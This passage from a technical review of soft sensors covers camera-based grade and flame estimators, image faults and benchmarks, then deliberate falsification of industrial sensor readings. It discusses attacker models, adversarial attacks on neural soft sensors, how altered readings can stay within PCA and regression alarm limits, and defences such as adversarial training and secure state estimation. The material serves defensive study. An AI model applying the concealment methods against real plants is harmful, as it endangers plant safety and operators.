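Some systems first measure these visible properties. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) reports that Metso's FrothSense+ estimates froth speed, colour, texture and bubble size, and that a large plant may have 100 flotation cells to monitor. The network in the tungsten study is instead trained to estimate grade directly from an image. It converts an image x into 256 internal features φ(x) and calculates the grade from those.

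Flame cameras work in a similar way. *Physics-Guided Generative Modelling of Oxy-Combustion Flame Images* (2026) explains that a flame's length and its distance from the burner affect burner wear, nitrogen oxide emissions and the risk that the flame blows out. The review *AI-Powered Surrogate Modelling for Multiscale Combustion* (2026) describes one model that estimates carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides from images of heavy-oil flames, and another that estimates engine cylinder pressure from flame images.

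### Why checks on single sensors don't carry over

| Cause | Change in the image | Process change it can resemble | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Darker and blurred, in the same place in every frame | Duller froth, weaker flame | Clean the lens and compare |
| Moved camera | Everything shifts, turns or changes size | Larger bubbles, longer flame | Fixed marks in view |
| Ageing lamp | Darker or unevenly lit | Duller froth | White reference tile |
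| Steam or dust | Low contrast that varies from moment to moment | Watery froth, smoky flame | Several frames over a few minutes |
| New material | New colours and textures | It is a process change | Feed records and laboratory samples |

Suppose passing bubbles make each pixel's brightness vary with a standard deviation of 20%, and the lamp loses 10% of its output. Each pixel changes by half a standard deviation, so a three-standard-deviation limit on single pixels will hardly ever detect the loss. The average brightness of the whole image might have a standard deviation of only 1%, in which case the same loss shifts it by ten standard deviations. A network that relies on overall brightness responds to that full shift.

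When the lamp dims, reconstructing a pixel from its neighbours doesn't help, because they have dimmed by the same fraction. The pixels stay consistent with each other, like the altered thermometer readings in cause C, which all moved together. The engineer can't just drop the faulty pixels either, because the lamp has affected them all.

### Checking the image first

The cheapest defence is to measure the image's average brightness, contrast and sharpness before the network uses it. A common measure of sharpness is the variance over the image of

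L(u, v) = I(u+1, v) + I(u−1, v) + I(u, v+1) + I(u, v−1) − 4·I(u, v),

where I(u, v) is the brightness of the pixel at column u and row v. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike and reduces this variance. But watery froth with large bubbles also has fewer sharp edges, so low sharpness can mean a dirty lens or a falling grade.

Movement helps to distinguish a smear on the lens from froth, because froth flows past while the smear stays in place. If the software averages 100 independent frames, the 20% variation in brightness from bubbles shrinks to 2%, and a smear that darkens its pixels by 10% stands out by five standard deviations. The method misses an even film over the whole lens, because it leaves no pattern, and steam, because it moves.

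Flat-field correction compensates for uneven lighting by dividing each image by a smooth background B:

corrected image = s·I/(B + ε),

where s is the average of B and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Depth-Aware Machine Learning Framework for Bubble Characterization in Two-Phase Flows* (2026) obtained B by heavily blurring one representative frame, then reused it for every image in a laboratory experiment with constant lighting. In a plant, if the lamp later loses 20% of its output and B stays the same, the corrected image is also 20% too dark. Recalculating B from new froth images would remove the lamp's loss along with any real change in the froth's brightness. A white tile beside the cell can distinguish them, since it dims with the lamp but not with the froth, provided nobody lets froth splash onto it.

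Software can use fixed marks to realign the image after someone knocks the camera. However, *PIAD* (2025) notes that changed lighting makes estimates of the camera's position less accurate, so the two faults are harder to correct together than separately.

If a technician still can't tell a dirty lens from a real change in the process, they can wipe the lens and compare the estimates before and after. If the grade has a correlation of 0.99 from one minute to the next, it typically moves by 0.14 standard deviations in a minute. A jump of 0.5 standard deviations in the estimate during a one-minute cleaning therefore suggests that dirt was affecting it.

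### Distance from the training images

Quality checks can't recognise a sharp, well-lit image of an unfamiliar ore. For that, the engineer can compare the network's features with those of the training images, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(φ(x) − μ).

Here μ is the mean of the training images' feature vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of those vectors. This is the T² statistic described earlier, with all components kept and features used instead of sensor readings.

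The covariance matters because features are correlated. If two features have averages of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, an image with features (2, 2) has a D² of 4.2, while one with (1, −1) has a D² of 20. The second image is closer to the average in ordinary distance but much less like the training images.

If the 256 features were normally distributed, the 99% limit for D² would be about 312. Real features rarely follow a normal distribution, so the engineer should set the limit using images kept out of training. The covariance matrix has 32,896 separate entries, and the tungsten study's 1,440 training images would give only a rough estimate of them. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the inverse more stable. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), which uses covariance in product inspection, lists only 60 to 391 training images per product, so a method with one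 feature vector per image would often have too few to estimate the matrix well.

Feature distance can raise false alarms and miss harmful shifts. A harmless change, such as a new reflection, may alter the network's features enough to raise an alarm. Training may also have made the features insensitive to the property that distinguishes a new ore, so that D² stays low while the estimate is wrong. If an ore changes the grade without changing the froth's appearance, no check on images can detect this hidden shift.

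The tungsten study instead uses feature distance to find the calibration images most similar to each new image, then sets the width of a conformal interval from the errors on those images. An image taken through a dirty lens still has nearest neighbours, even if they are far away. Because the interval's width depends on their errors and not their distance, it can stay narrow for an image unlike anything in the training data. The engineer would need a separate limit on distance to catch such images.

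### Training with simulated corruptions

An engineer can also darken, blur or shade the training images without changing the target, so that the network learns to give the same estimate. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) gives a useful range of settings from its test of inspection methods, which applies one or two changes to each test image. The changes include blur, noise, shadows, a different camera position, and brightness and contrast from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original.

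Adding random brightness errors during training can remove useful information. Suppose froth brightness predicts grade with a random error of 0.2, and bubble size predicts it with an independent error of 0.4. The best weighted average gives brightness a weight of 0.8 and has a typical error of 0.18. With random brightness errors of 0.5 added during training, the best weight falls to 0.36. A lamp fault that lowers the brightness reading by 0.5 then shifts the estimate by 0.18 instead of 0.40, but the typical error with a healthy lamp rises to 0.27.

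Simulated corruptions cover only the problems the engineer thought of. Uniform darkening, for example, does not closely resemble slurry dried on one corner of a lens. Real images taken before and after lens cleanings would be better training data.

### Re-estimating normalisation in use

Many image networks rescale each internal feature z to (z − m)/s, where m and s are its average and standard deviation in the training data. Test-time normalisation recalculates m and s from recent images, which requires no laboratory measurements. If a weaker lamp multiplies z by 0.8, the recalculated m and s change by the same factor, and the rescaled feature returns to its old value. The method suits networks that store m and s, which vision transformers usually don't because they normalise each image separately.

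Like the matching of sensor averages described earlier, it can remove real changes in the process from the estimates. If the software uses only the last hour's images, it will estimate an ordinary grade for an hour of richer ore. Using several days of images reduces this error but delays the response to a failing lamp.

For inspection, *Robust AD* (2025) tested GNL, a method that normalises during use, against PatchCore, a standard method that compares parts of an image with stored examples. GNL did not improve on PatchCore on images of piled packets, but it was significantly better at locating defects on the data sets with marked defects, probably because the normalisation increased contrast.

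### Comparing the camera with ordinary sensors

Measurements of air flow, slurry level and reagent doses don't depend on the camera's lens or lamp. An engineer can build a second soft sensor from them and chart the difference between the two estimates. If the random errors have standard deviations of 0.3 for the camera's estimate and 0.6 for the other, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.67. Detecting a camera bias of 0.5 at three standard errors takes 17 independent comparisons, which can still be quicker than waiting for as many laboratory results.

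Estimators for other processes pair cameras with different sensors. *AI-Powered Flare Combustion Efficiency Estimation* (2026) combines thermal cameras with a gas analyser. For laser metal printing, *Integrating Machine Learning with Multimodal Monitoring System Utilizing Acoustic and Vision Sensing* (2025) combines a camera that records the surface of the melt pool with an acoustic sensor that responds to events beneath it.

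A disagreement between the two estimates doesn't show which is wrong, and a new ore can make both wrong in the same direction. Until a laboratory result shows whether either is right, the plant needs one of the fallbacks described earlier.

### Lighting tests on inspection images

The best-controlled evidence on changed lighting comes from product inspection, where a model detects defects rather than estimating a quantity. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of object. Models train only on defect-free images under regular lighting. MVTec, the company that publishes the data, provides one hidden test set with that lighting and another of the same scenes, with the same objects and defects, under varied lighting.

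*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on these images. The table gives the F1 scores (in percent) of three entries and three older methods for marking defective pixels.

| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL (winner) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |
| RoBiS | 51.0 | 46.5 | 9% |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10% |
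| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |

The mixed set includes some images with regular lighting, so these figures probably understate the effect of a complete change in lighting. PatchCore's small relative fall means little because its score was already close to zero. Heckler-Kram and colleagues credit the entries' wide use of simulated corruptions, but the entries also had stronger networks, larger images and better processing of the results, and the competition can't separate these effects. SuperAD achieved its result without training, by comparing features with those of stored normal images, which is encouraging for methods based on feature distance.

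*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) shows how misleading a clean benchmark can be. They retrained the method behind several of the competition's entries and measured how often it scored a defective product higher than a good one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The method did so 99.7% of the time on the older MVTec AD images and 63.4% of the time on MVTec AD 2.

Lighting explains only a small part of that difference, since the score was already down to 68.2% under regular lighting. Underexposure lowered it by 4.0 points, while overexposure raised it by 1.1. The overall figure, 63.4%, is slightly lower than that for any single lighting condition. This suggests that a good product in one light can score as high as a defective one in another, which would matter to a plant with a single alarm limit. The evidence comes from one training run, with only 4 to 12 good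 images per product and condition.

Unfamiliar scenes can lower performance more than changed lighting. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds of the older MVTec images with random textures, scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points. Liang and Osorio Rivera also tested a model trained on one collection of products on two others without changing it, and it scored 69.2% and 51.5%. Adapting about 5% of its parameters raised these scores to 98.2% and 94.4%. This adaptation needed only images of good products, but adapting a grade estimator would require new images with laboratory values.

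These inspection results are the closest available evidence for state estimation under changed lighting, but they can't be used to predict errors in grade or temperature. A lighting change in inspection tends to cause false rejects, which staff may notice, while in a state estimator it can produce a wrong but plausible number. The benchmark also doesn't cover steam, dirt building up on a lens or months of service.

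### Evidence from flotation plants

The tungsten study matched 1,800 images from January to June 2022 to roughly hourly laboratory values. Its 90% intervals covered 92.2% of the test values. But a rigidly mounted camera and a dedicated lamp kept the imaging stable, and the study reports no separate results for a dirty lens or a weaker lamp. It splits the data 8:1:1 without stating whether the test images were the most recent. If the split was random, the test was much easier than a time-ordered one. The study therefore shows that the method can work on six months of plant images, but not that a model trained in January would still be accurate in June.

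*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Grade Prediction of Froth Flotation* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses domain adaptation to address changed lighting and other disturbances in a zinc plant. The network predicted the grade correctly for 60.7% of images from the new conditions, compared with 51.2% for an earlier domain adaptation method, but it was still wrong for about two images in five.

Comparable evidence for furnace cameras over several months is hard to find. A plant can start collecting its own by saving images from just before and after each lens cleaning and lamp replacement, along with a laboratory sample or gas analysis from the same time.

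## Defending against deliberately altered readings

The harm an attacker can do depends on what they can read, what they can change and what they know about the estimator. An engineer has to specify all three before choosing a defence, because a method that works against an attacker who controls one thermometer may be useless against one who controls the whole network.

### What the attacker can read, change and know

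Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) classify attackers roughly this way in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. The table shows the two extremes.

| | Limited attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The signals of one local controller | All readings, including past records |
| Changes | A few sensors, by small amounts | Every sensor, by any amount |
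| Knows | That the plant uses some learned model | The model, its parameters and the alarm limits |

Sensors usually connect to the network through local controllers, so an intruder who takes over one controller may gain control of every sensor attached to it. Many field devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption.

The effect of altered readings also depends on where the change happens. If an intruder alters readings between the local controllers and the control room, the operators and the soft sensor receive false values while the local controllers still receive true ones. Inferential control removes that protection because it sends the soft sensor's false estimate back to the controllers.

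Keeping the model secret helps only a little. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* that attackers usually lack the real model, so they train a substitute on intercepted data. Changes that mislead the substitute often mislead the real model too, though less reliably.

The best-known real case is Stuxnet, malware that altered the speed of nuclear centrifuges while reporting false sensor readings. It didn't involve a learned estimator, and the attacks on soft sensors described below were all research experiments.

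### The worst case for a linear estimator

Suppose an attacker can change every reading by at most e. If reading i changes by δᵢ, a linear estimate changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

No term can be larger than e·|wᵢ|, and all the terms reach that size together when each change has the same sign as its weight. The worst error is therefore

e·(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

If an attacker can change each reading by at most e, a linear estimate can shift by at most e times the sum of the absolute weights. This limit is e for the average of three thermometers and 9e for the earlier estimator 5x₁ − 4x₂. If the attacker can reach only s sensors, the sum includes only the s largest absolute weights, so one altered thermometer shifts the average by at most e/3.

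Random errors partly cancel, but deliberate errors can be chosen so that they all shift the estimate in the same direction. Suppose a soft sensor has 340 inputs, as many as the ethylene model at Oita, and each weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. If the inputs have independent random errors with a standard deviation of e, the estimate has a typical error of 0.37e. Deliberately changing each input by e can shift the estimate by 6.8e, about 18 times as much.

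A neural network doesn't multiply each input by a fixed weight, but for small changes, the slope of its estimate with respect to each input acts as that weight. Changes too small to notice in any one reading can therefore add up to a large error. For larger changes, the slopes vary, so the formula is only approximate.

### Attacks on neural soft sensors since 2022

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* (Kong and Ge, 2022) was the first paper to examine how existing attack methods work on soft sensors. Kong and Ge also proposed attacks aimed directly at the model's output, which they argue are harder to notice and more likely to lead technicians into a wrong operation. In their experiments on an ammonia synthesis process, the resulting false estimates could have led staff to cut the feed or lower the reaction temperature unnecessarily.

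Later papers mostly vary the false estimate that the attack aims to produce. *Adversarial Attacks for Neural Network-Based Industrial Soft Sensors* (Chen, Zhu and He, 2024) presents a "mirror output" attack and a translated version of it. Guo, Liu and Liu (2024) present a knowledge-guided attack that uses a mechanistic model, built from the physics of the process, so the attacker needs no laboratory values. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) use diffusion models, which are also behind many image generators, for attacks with several targets.

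Guo and colleagues tested several of these attacks on the same soft sensor, so the effects are easier to compare. The sensor estimates a quality variable in silicon crystal growth from eight readings, such as heater power and crystal diameter. The researchers assumed that the attacker had a substitute network with a different structure but similar accuracy. Their own attack improves on the knowledge-guided one, and they limited each change it makes to 5% of the input's range.

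On unaltered readings, the mean absolute error was 1.2 thousandths. It rose to 11.4 under the direct-output attack, 4.1 under the knowledge-guided attack and 3.1 under the improved version. The direct-output attack shifted the output so much that Guo and colleagues doubt its practical value. The improved attack produced estimates within 0.2 thousandths of the mechanistic model's on average, so operators who compared the two would not have noticed the attack.

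That last figure also suggests that the harm was limited. If the altered estimates were 3.1 from the truth but only 0.2 from the mechanistic model, the mechanistic model itself must have been about 3 from the truth. The attack made the neural soft sensor roughly as inaccurate as the physical model it was meant to improve on. This is a real loss, but much less harmful than if the attack had forced the sensor to report an arbitrary false value.

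### Changes that stay within the alarm limits

Cause C leaves SPE unchanged because all three thermometers move together. An attacker can avoid raising SPE in any PCA monitor in the same way, by adding Pa to the readings, where P holds the components the monitor keeps and a is any list of numbers. The reconstruction then also moves by Pa, so the difference between it and the readings stays the same.

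An attacker who can't alter every sensor's readings has fewer ways to avoid detection. The next table gives the largest error that keeps SPE below its limit of 0.37 and T² below 6.63, assuming normal readings of zero and no random noise.

| Thermometers altered | Largest error in the average without an alarm | Statistic that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | SPE |
| Two | 0.50 | SPE |
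| All three | 2.6 | T² |

Under inferential control, even the last limit disappears, because the controller moves the process until the altered readings look normal.

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied the same problem on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. Their monitor predicts each of five critical readings, such as reactor pressure, from the other sensors and the control signals. It raises an alarm when a reading differs from its prediction by more than a threshold. They assume a worst-case attacker who knows the plant and the detectors completely but can alter only a limited number of sensors. In one simulation, false readings drove the reactor pressure past its safety limit of 3,000 kPa in about two hours.

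Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than linear regression, but they usually let an attacker alter the readings further without being detected, often much further. An average of the two models was also more vulnerable than the linear model alone. Replacing a linear monitor with a neural one to gain accuracy may therefore make altered readings harder for a plant to detect.

Ghafouri and colleagues retune the thresholds, tightening the detector where an unnoticed change does most harm and loosening the one where it does least, so that the total number of false alarms stays the same. They report a significant reduction in the worst effect for linear regression. The possible gain depends on how the residuals are distributed. Their target of one false alarm an hour, shared equally among five detectors, allows each a false alarm on 0.2% of readings. If the residuals were normally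 distributed, giving one detector the whole allowance would lower its threshold only from 3.09 to 2.58 standard deviations, or 17%. One false alarm an hour is also more than most control-room operators would accept.

Researchers have also deceived neural anomaly detectors for water plants. Erba and colleagues did so on water distribution data and an industrial test bed, and Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, did so on two water test beds that also had fixed rules for checking the readings. However, *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) reports that hiding an attack from the detector sometimes removed the physical effect the attacker wanted. This shows that concealment can be difficult, but the tests covered only attacks already in the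 data set and don't establish that the detector is safe.

Fault classifiers, which identify the type of fault, are also vulnerable. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) reports that changing a single variable misled classifiers on Tennessee Eastman data almost as often as the strongest known method that changes every variable. An attacker who controls only one sensor may still do harm, because the model may depend heavily on that sensor.

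### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered readings by including them in its training. It chooses the parameters θ that minimise

Σᵢ max (yᵢ − f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ))²,

where the maximum covers all changes δᵢ of at most e per sensor. In each round, the software looks for the changes that currently do most harm, then adjusts the model to reduce the resulting error. For a neural network the search is only approximate, so a better search may still find changes that mislead the finished model.

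For a linear estimator, the maximum has an exact form:

(|rᵢ| + e·(|w₁| + |w₂| + …))².

Here rᵢ is the error on the unaltered record. Training therefore weighs ordinary accuracy against the sum of the absolute weights.

Making a soft sensor robust to altered readings can make it less accurate on normal days. Suppose it can estimate y either as 10(x₁ − x₂), where each reading has a random error of 0.01, or as x₃, which has a random error of 0.3. The first estimate has a typical error of 0.14, so ordinary training produces a model that relies mainly on it. If an attacker can change each reading by 0.05, the worst added error is 1.0 for the first estimate and 0.05 for the second. Adversarial training therefore shifts the model towards x₃, which roughly doubles its error on normal days.

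Guo and colleagues found a larger drawback in the silicon experiment. They compared ordinary adversarial training with a domain-adaptive version, which adds a classifier that distinguishes altered from unaltered readings by the network's internal features and trains the network to make those features indistinguishable between the two. They trained both versions with the improved knowledge-guided attack. The table gives mean absolute errors in thousandths.

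| Readings | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | Domain-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Improved knowledge-guided attack | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge-guided attack | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Direct-output attack | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| RNAA (another existing attack) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Ordinary adversarial training nearly tripled the error on unaltered readings, so a plant under attack for only one hour a year would do better without it. The trained network was also more accurate on two kinds of altered readings than on normal ones. Guo and colleagues call this robust overfitting, meaning that learning the altered examples has made the network worse on normal ones.

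The domain-adaptive version avoided that drawback and removed almost all the added error from the two knowledge-guided attacks, which resemble the one used in training. But it did practically nothing against RNAA, and the direct-output attack still raised the error to more than four times its normal level. The experiment covered only one process and 200 altered test samples, so it can't show how the method would perform against a new kind of attack.

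Training on altered samples helped the water-plant detectors even less. Jia and colleagues found that it rarely enabled them to recognise an attack unless the changes were large. The fault classifiers benefited more. Zhuo and colleagues report that adversarial training defended them efficiently against changes to one variable and also improved their accuracy. Defending against changes to one variable is easier than defending against changes to many, which may explain part of the difference.

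### Combining detection with adversarial training

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a detector with a retrained soft sensor in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*. Detectors recognise large changes well but miss small ones, while adversarial training tends to overfit. The detector therefore screens out readings with large changes, and the rest go to a soft sensor trained only on small changes. The researchers argue, with a proof, that this restriction reduces overfitting. The training also "anchors" the network's internal features, presumably by tying those of an altered sample to those of the original.

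In tests using four existing attacks on a soft sensor for the thermal deformation of a rotor, the detector's accuracy for large changes was between 98.4% and 99.6%, and it found at least 97.9% of the altered samples.

The detector's precision would be lower in a plant, where attacks are rare. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it flagged 0.3% to 1.4% of the samples without large changes. At one reading a minute, that would be about 5 to 20 false alarms a day. If the plant were under attack for one hour a year, fewer than 4% of the flagged readings would be altered, even at the lowest of these rates. The plant would also need a fallback for every flagged reading, because the method gives no estimate from it.

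For small changes, the mean absolute errors were as follows.

| Attack | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, defended | Altered, no defence | Altered, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct output | 0.0391 | 0.0386 | 0.0421 | 0.0282 |
| Knowledge-guided | 0.0341 | 0.0349 | 0.0415 | 0.0197 |
| Improved knowledge-guided | 0.0329 | 0.0338 | 0.0446 | 0.0136 |
| Generative network (KAGAN) | 0.0326 | 0.0328 | 0.0375 | 0.0263 |

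Under the knowledge-guided attack, the defence reduced the error from 0.0415 to 0.0197, while the error on unaltered readings rose only from 0.0341 to 0.0349. Ordinary adversarial training restricted to small changes reached 0.0238, so most of the gain came from the choice of training examples. Anchoring the features accounted for the rest. The threat was also modest, since small changes raised the undefended model's error by only 8% to 36%.

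Under all four attacks in the table, the defended model was more accurate on altered readings than on unaltered ones. This is strange, because an attack should lower accuracy or, at most, leave it unchanged. Overfitting in the earlier sense doesn't explain this well, because the defended model lost almost no accuracy on normal readings.

The altered and unaltered samples may have come from different moments, some easier to estimate than others. The table gives some support for this. The undefended model's error on unaltered readings shouldn't depend on the attack, but it ranges from 0.0326 to 0.0391, so either the samples or the models must have differed between tests.

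The alterations may also have added information about the true value. Suppose the average of the three thermometers has its usual random error of 0.12, and the model also receives a fourth reading that contains no information about the composition. An attacker who knows the true composition raises the fourth reading when the average is too high and lowers it when the average is too low. A model trained on such records can learn to correct in the opposite direction, which reduces its typical error to 0.07 and makes it more accurate than it would be with normal data. Real attackers don't know the true value, but knowledge-guided attacks use a mechanistic model's estimate, and a network could learn something from the resulting changes. Running the defended model on the same moments with and without the alteration would test the first explanation, and using attacks that have no access to the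 target or the mechanistic model would test the second.

The reported tests also don't include an attacker who knows about both the detector and the retrained soft sensor and plans around them. All four attacks existed before the combined method. The method could be weakest against changes just below the detector's threshold, which may be larger than those the soft sensor was trained on. Guo and colleagues did examine how the results vary with the threshold. Before relying on the method, an engineer should have an independent team with full knowledge of both parts test it on a copy of the model outside the plant.

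### How many altered sensors an estimator can tolerate

Secure state estimation assumes a limit on the number of altered sensors, but not on the size of the changes, and establishes when the remaining readings still determine the state. A state is observable from a set of sensors if their readings over time are consistent with only one value of the state. In a system without noise, an estimator can always recover the state despite s altered sensors only if the state remains observable after the removal of any 2s sensors.

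The factor of two arises because altering different sets of sensors can produce the same readings. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example with five sensors, two of them altered. The readings from sensors 2 and 3 fit one state, those from sensors 4 and 5 fit another, and the reading from sensor 1 fits both. An attacker could have produced these readings by altering either pair, so no calculation can identify the true state. Removing sensors 2 to 5 leaves only sensor 1, which can't distinguish the two states.

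Each of the three thermometers determines the composition by itself, so the state remains observable after any two are removed. The plant can therefore tolerate one altered thermometer. Taking the median achieves this, because one false reading cannot push it outside the range of the two unaltered ones. If two thermometers could be altered, readings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 might mean that one was altered or that two were, and the majority might be wrong. The disagreement would still show that at least one had been altered. In cause C all three are altered, which is beyond the limit even for detection.

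*A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) finds that nonlinear systems also need more than twice as many sensors as the attacker alters. If the attacker also controls r actuators, the remaining sensors must determine the state even when the signals to any 2r actuators are unknown, according to *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019).

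These conditions are harder to check in a plant, where sensors measure different quantities. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (Zhang, Xia and Liu, 2018) proves that finding the smallest number of sensors whose loss destroys observability is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large system. The paper also gives two fast algorithms for structures that practical systems often have.

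A plant may not need to recover the state exactly. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) shows that the error can remain bounded under a weaker condition, called detectability, which applies only to the parts of the state that don't settle by themselves. If a vessel always cools towards room temperature, for example, an error in its estimated temperature fades even without a thermometer. A stable process may need far fewer sensors than exact recovery requires.

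Two other papers go beyond the usual limit. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) estimates a set of possible states instead of a single one. It allows the attacker to alter as many as all but one of the sensors, provided that the untouched sensors are always enough to determine the state and the noise has known limits. For the thermometers, with readings of 1.5, 0 and 0 and noise of at most 0.5, this approach gives a composition either between −0.5 and 0.5 or between 1 and 2. An operator can't control quality precisely with that answer but can stop the process if either range is unsafe.

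*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports exact reconstruction with half or more of the sensors altered, under additional conditions. Those conditions can't always hold, because if an attacker makes two of three thermometers agree on a false value, the readings are the same as if that value were true and the third thermometer were altered.

### Independent sensors and authenticated signals

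Three thermometers connected to the same local controller give no protection against an attacker who takes over that controller, because the attacker can alter all three readings. If each thermometer reports through a different controller, the same intrusion alters only one reading, and the median of the three stays within the range of the other two. Spreading existing sensors across controllers may therefore improve security more than adding another sensor to the same controller.

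Authentication protects a reading on its way through the network. The sensor or its transmitter uses a secret key to calculate a code from the reading and a counter, then sends the code with the reading for the receiver to check. An intruder who lacks the key can't change the reading without invalidating the code, and the counter lets the receiver reject an old reading that is sent again. Erba and colleagues expect full authentication to prevent altered readings at the process level but also to hinder normal operation. They note that an intruder could instead attack the computer that runs the detector or stores the records.

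A valid authentication code shows only that the message was created with the device's key. It doesn't protect against an attacker who heats the thermometer, takes over the transmitter or steals the key.

Authenticating even one thermometer would expose cause C. Each reading has a random error of 0.2, so the difference between the average of the two unauthenticated thermometers and the authenticated one has a standard deviation of 0.24. A shift of 0.5 exceeds three standard errors after three independent comparisons. The plant could then use the authenticated thermometer alone, with a typical error of 0.2 instead of 0.12. In a larger plant, it makes sense to first authenticate a group of sensors whose readings are enough to determine the state.

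Laboratory samples offer a similar check because a technician takes them by hand. They reveal altered readings (cause C) as slowly as they reveal a new feed (cause B), and they do so only if the results reach the engineer by a route that the intruder can't alter.

### Controlling the process during an attack

Resilient control is meant to keep the process safe after an attack is detected and until trustworthy readings return. In *Physics-informed machine learning in cyber-attack detection and resilient control of chemical processes*, Wu, Wang and Wu (2024) train a detector with a loss function that includes knowledge about cyber-attacks. After an alarm, an extended Kalman filter supplies estimated states to the controller until redundant sensors take over.

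Such a filter can bridge only a short gap if it has no other sensor. In the earlier random-walk example, the error variance is 0.5 while readings arrive and grows by 0.5 at every step without them. After ten steps without readings, the typical error has risen from 0.7 to 2.3. A more predictable process allows a longer gap, but the filter could not correct for a hidden change in the feed during that time.

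The filter's starting estimate, like a held value, has to date from before the attack, not just before the alarm, unless an independent measurement can replace it. Wu and colleagues illustrate the method on one chemical process, and it can begin only after the detector detects the attack. For an attack such as cause C, limiting how far the controller may move the valves without a confirming laboratory sample would restrict the damage even when no alarm sounds.
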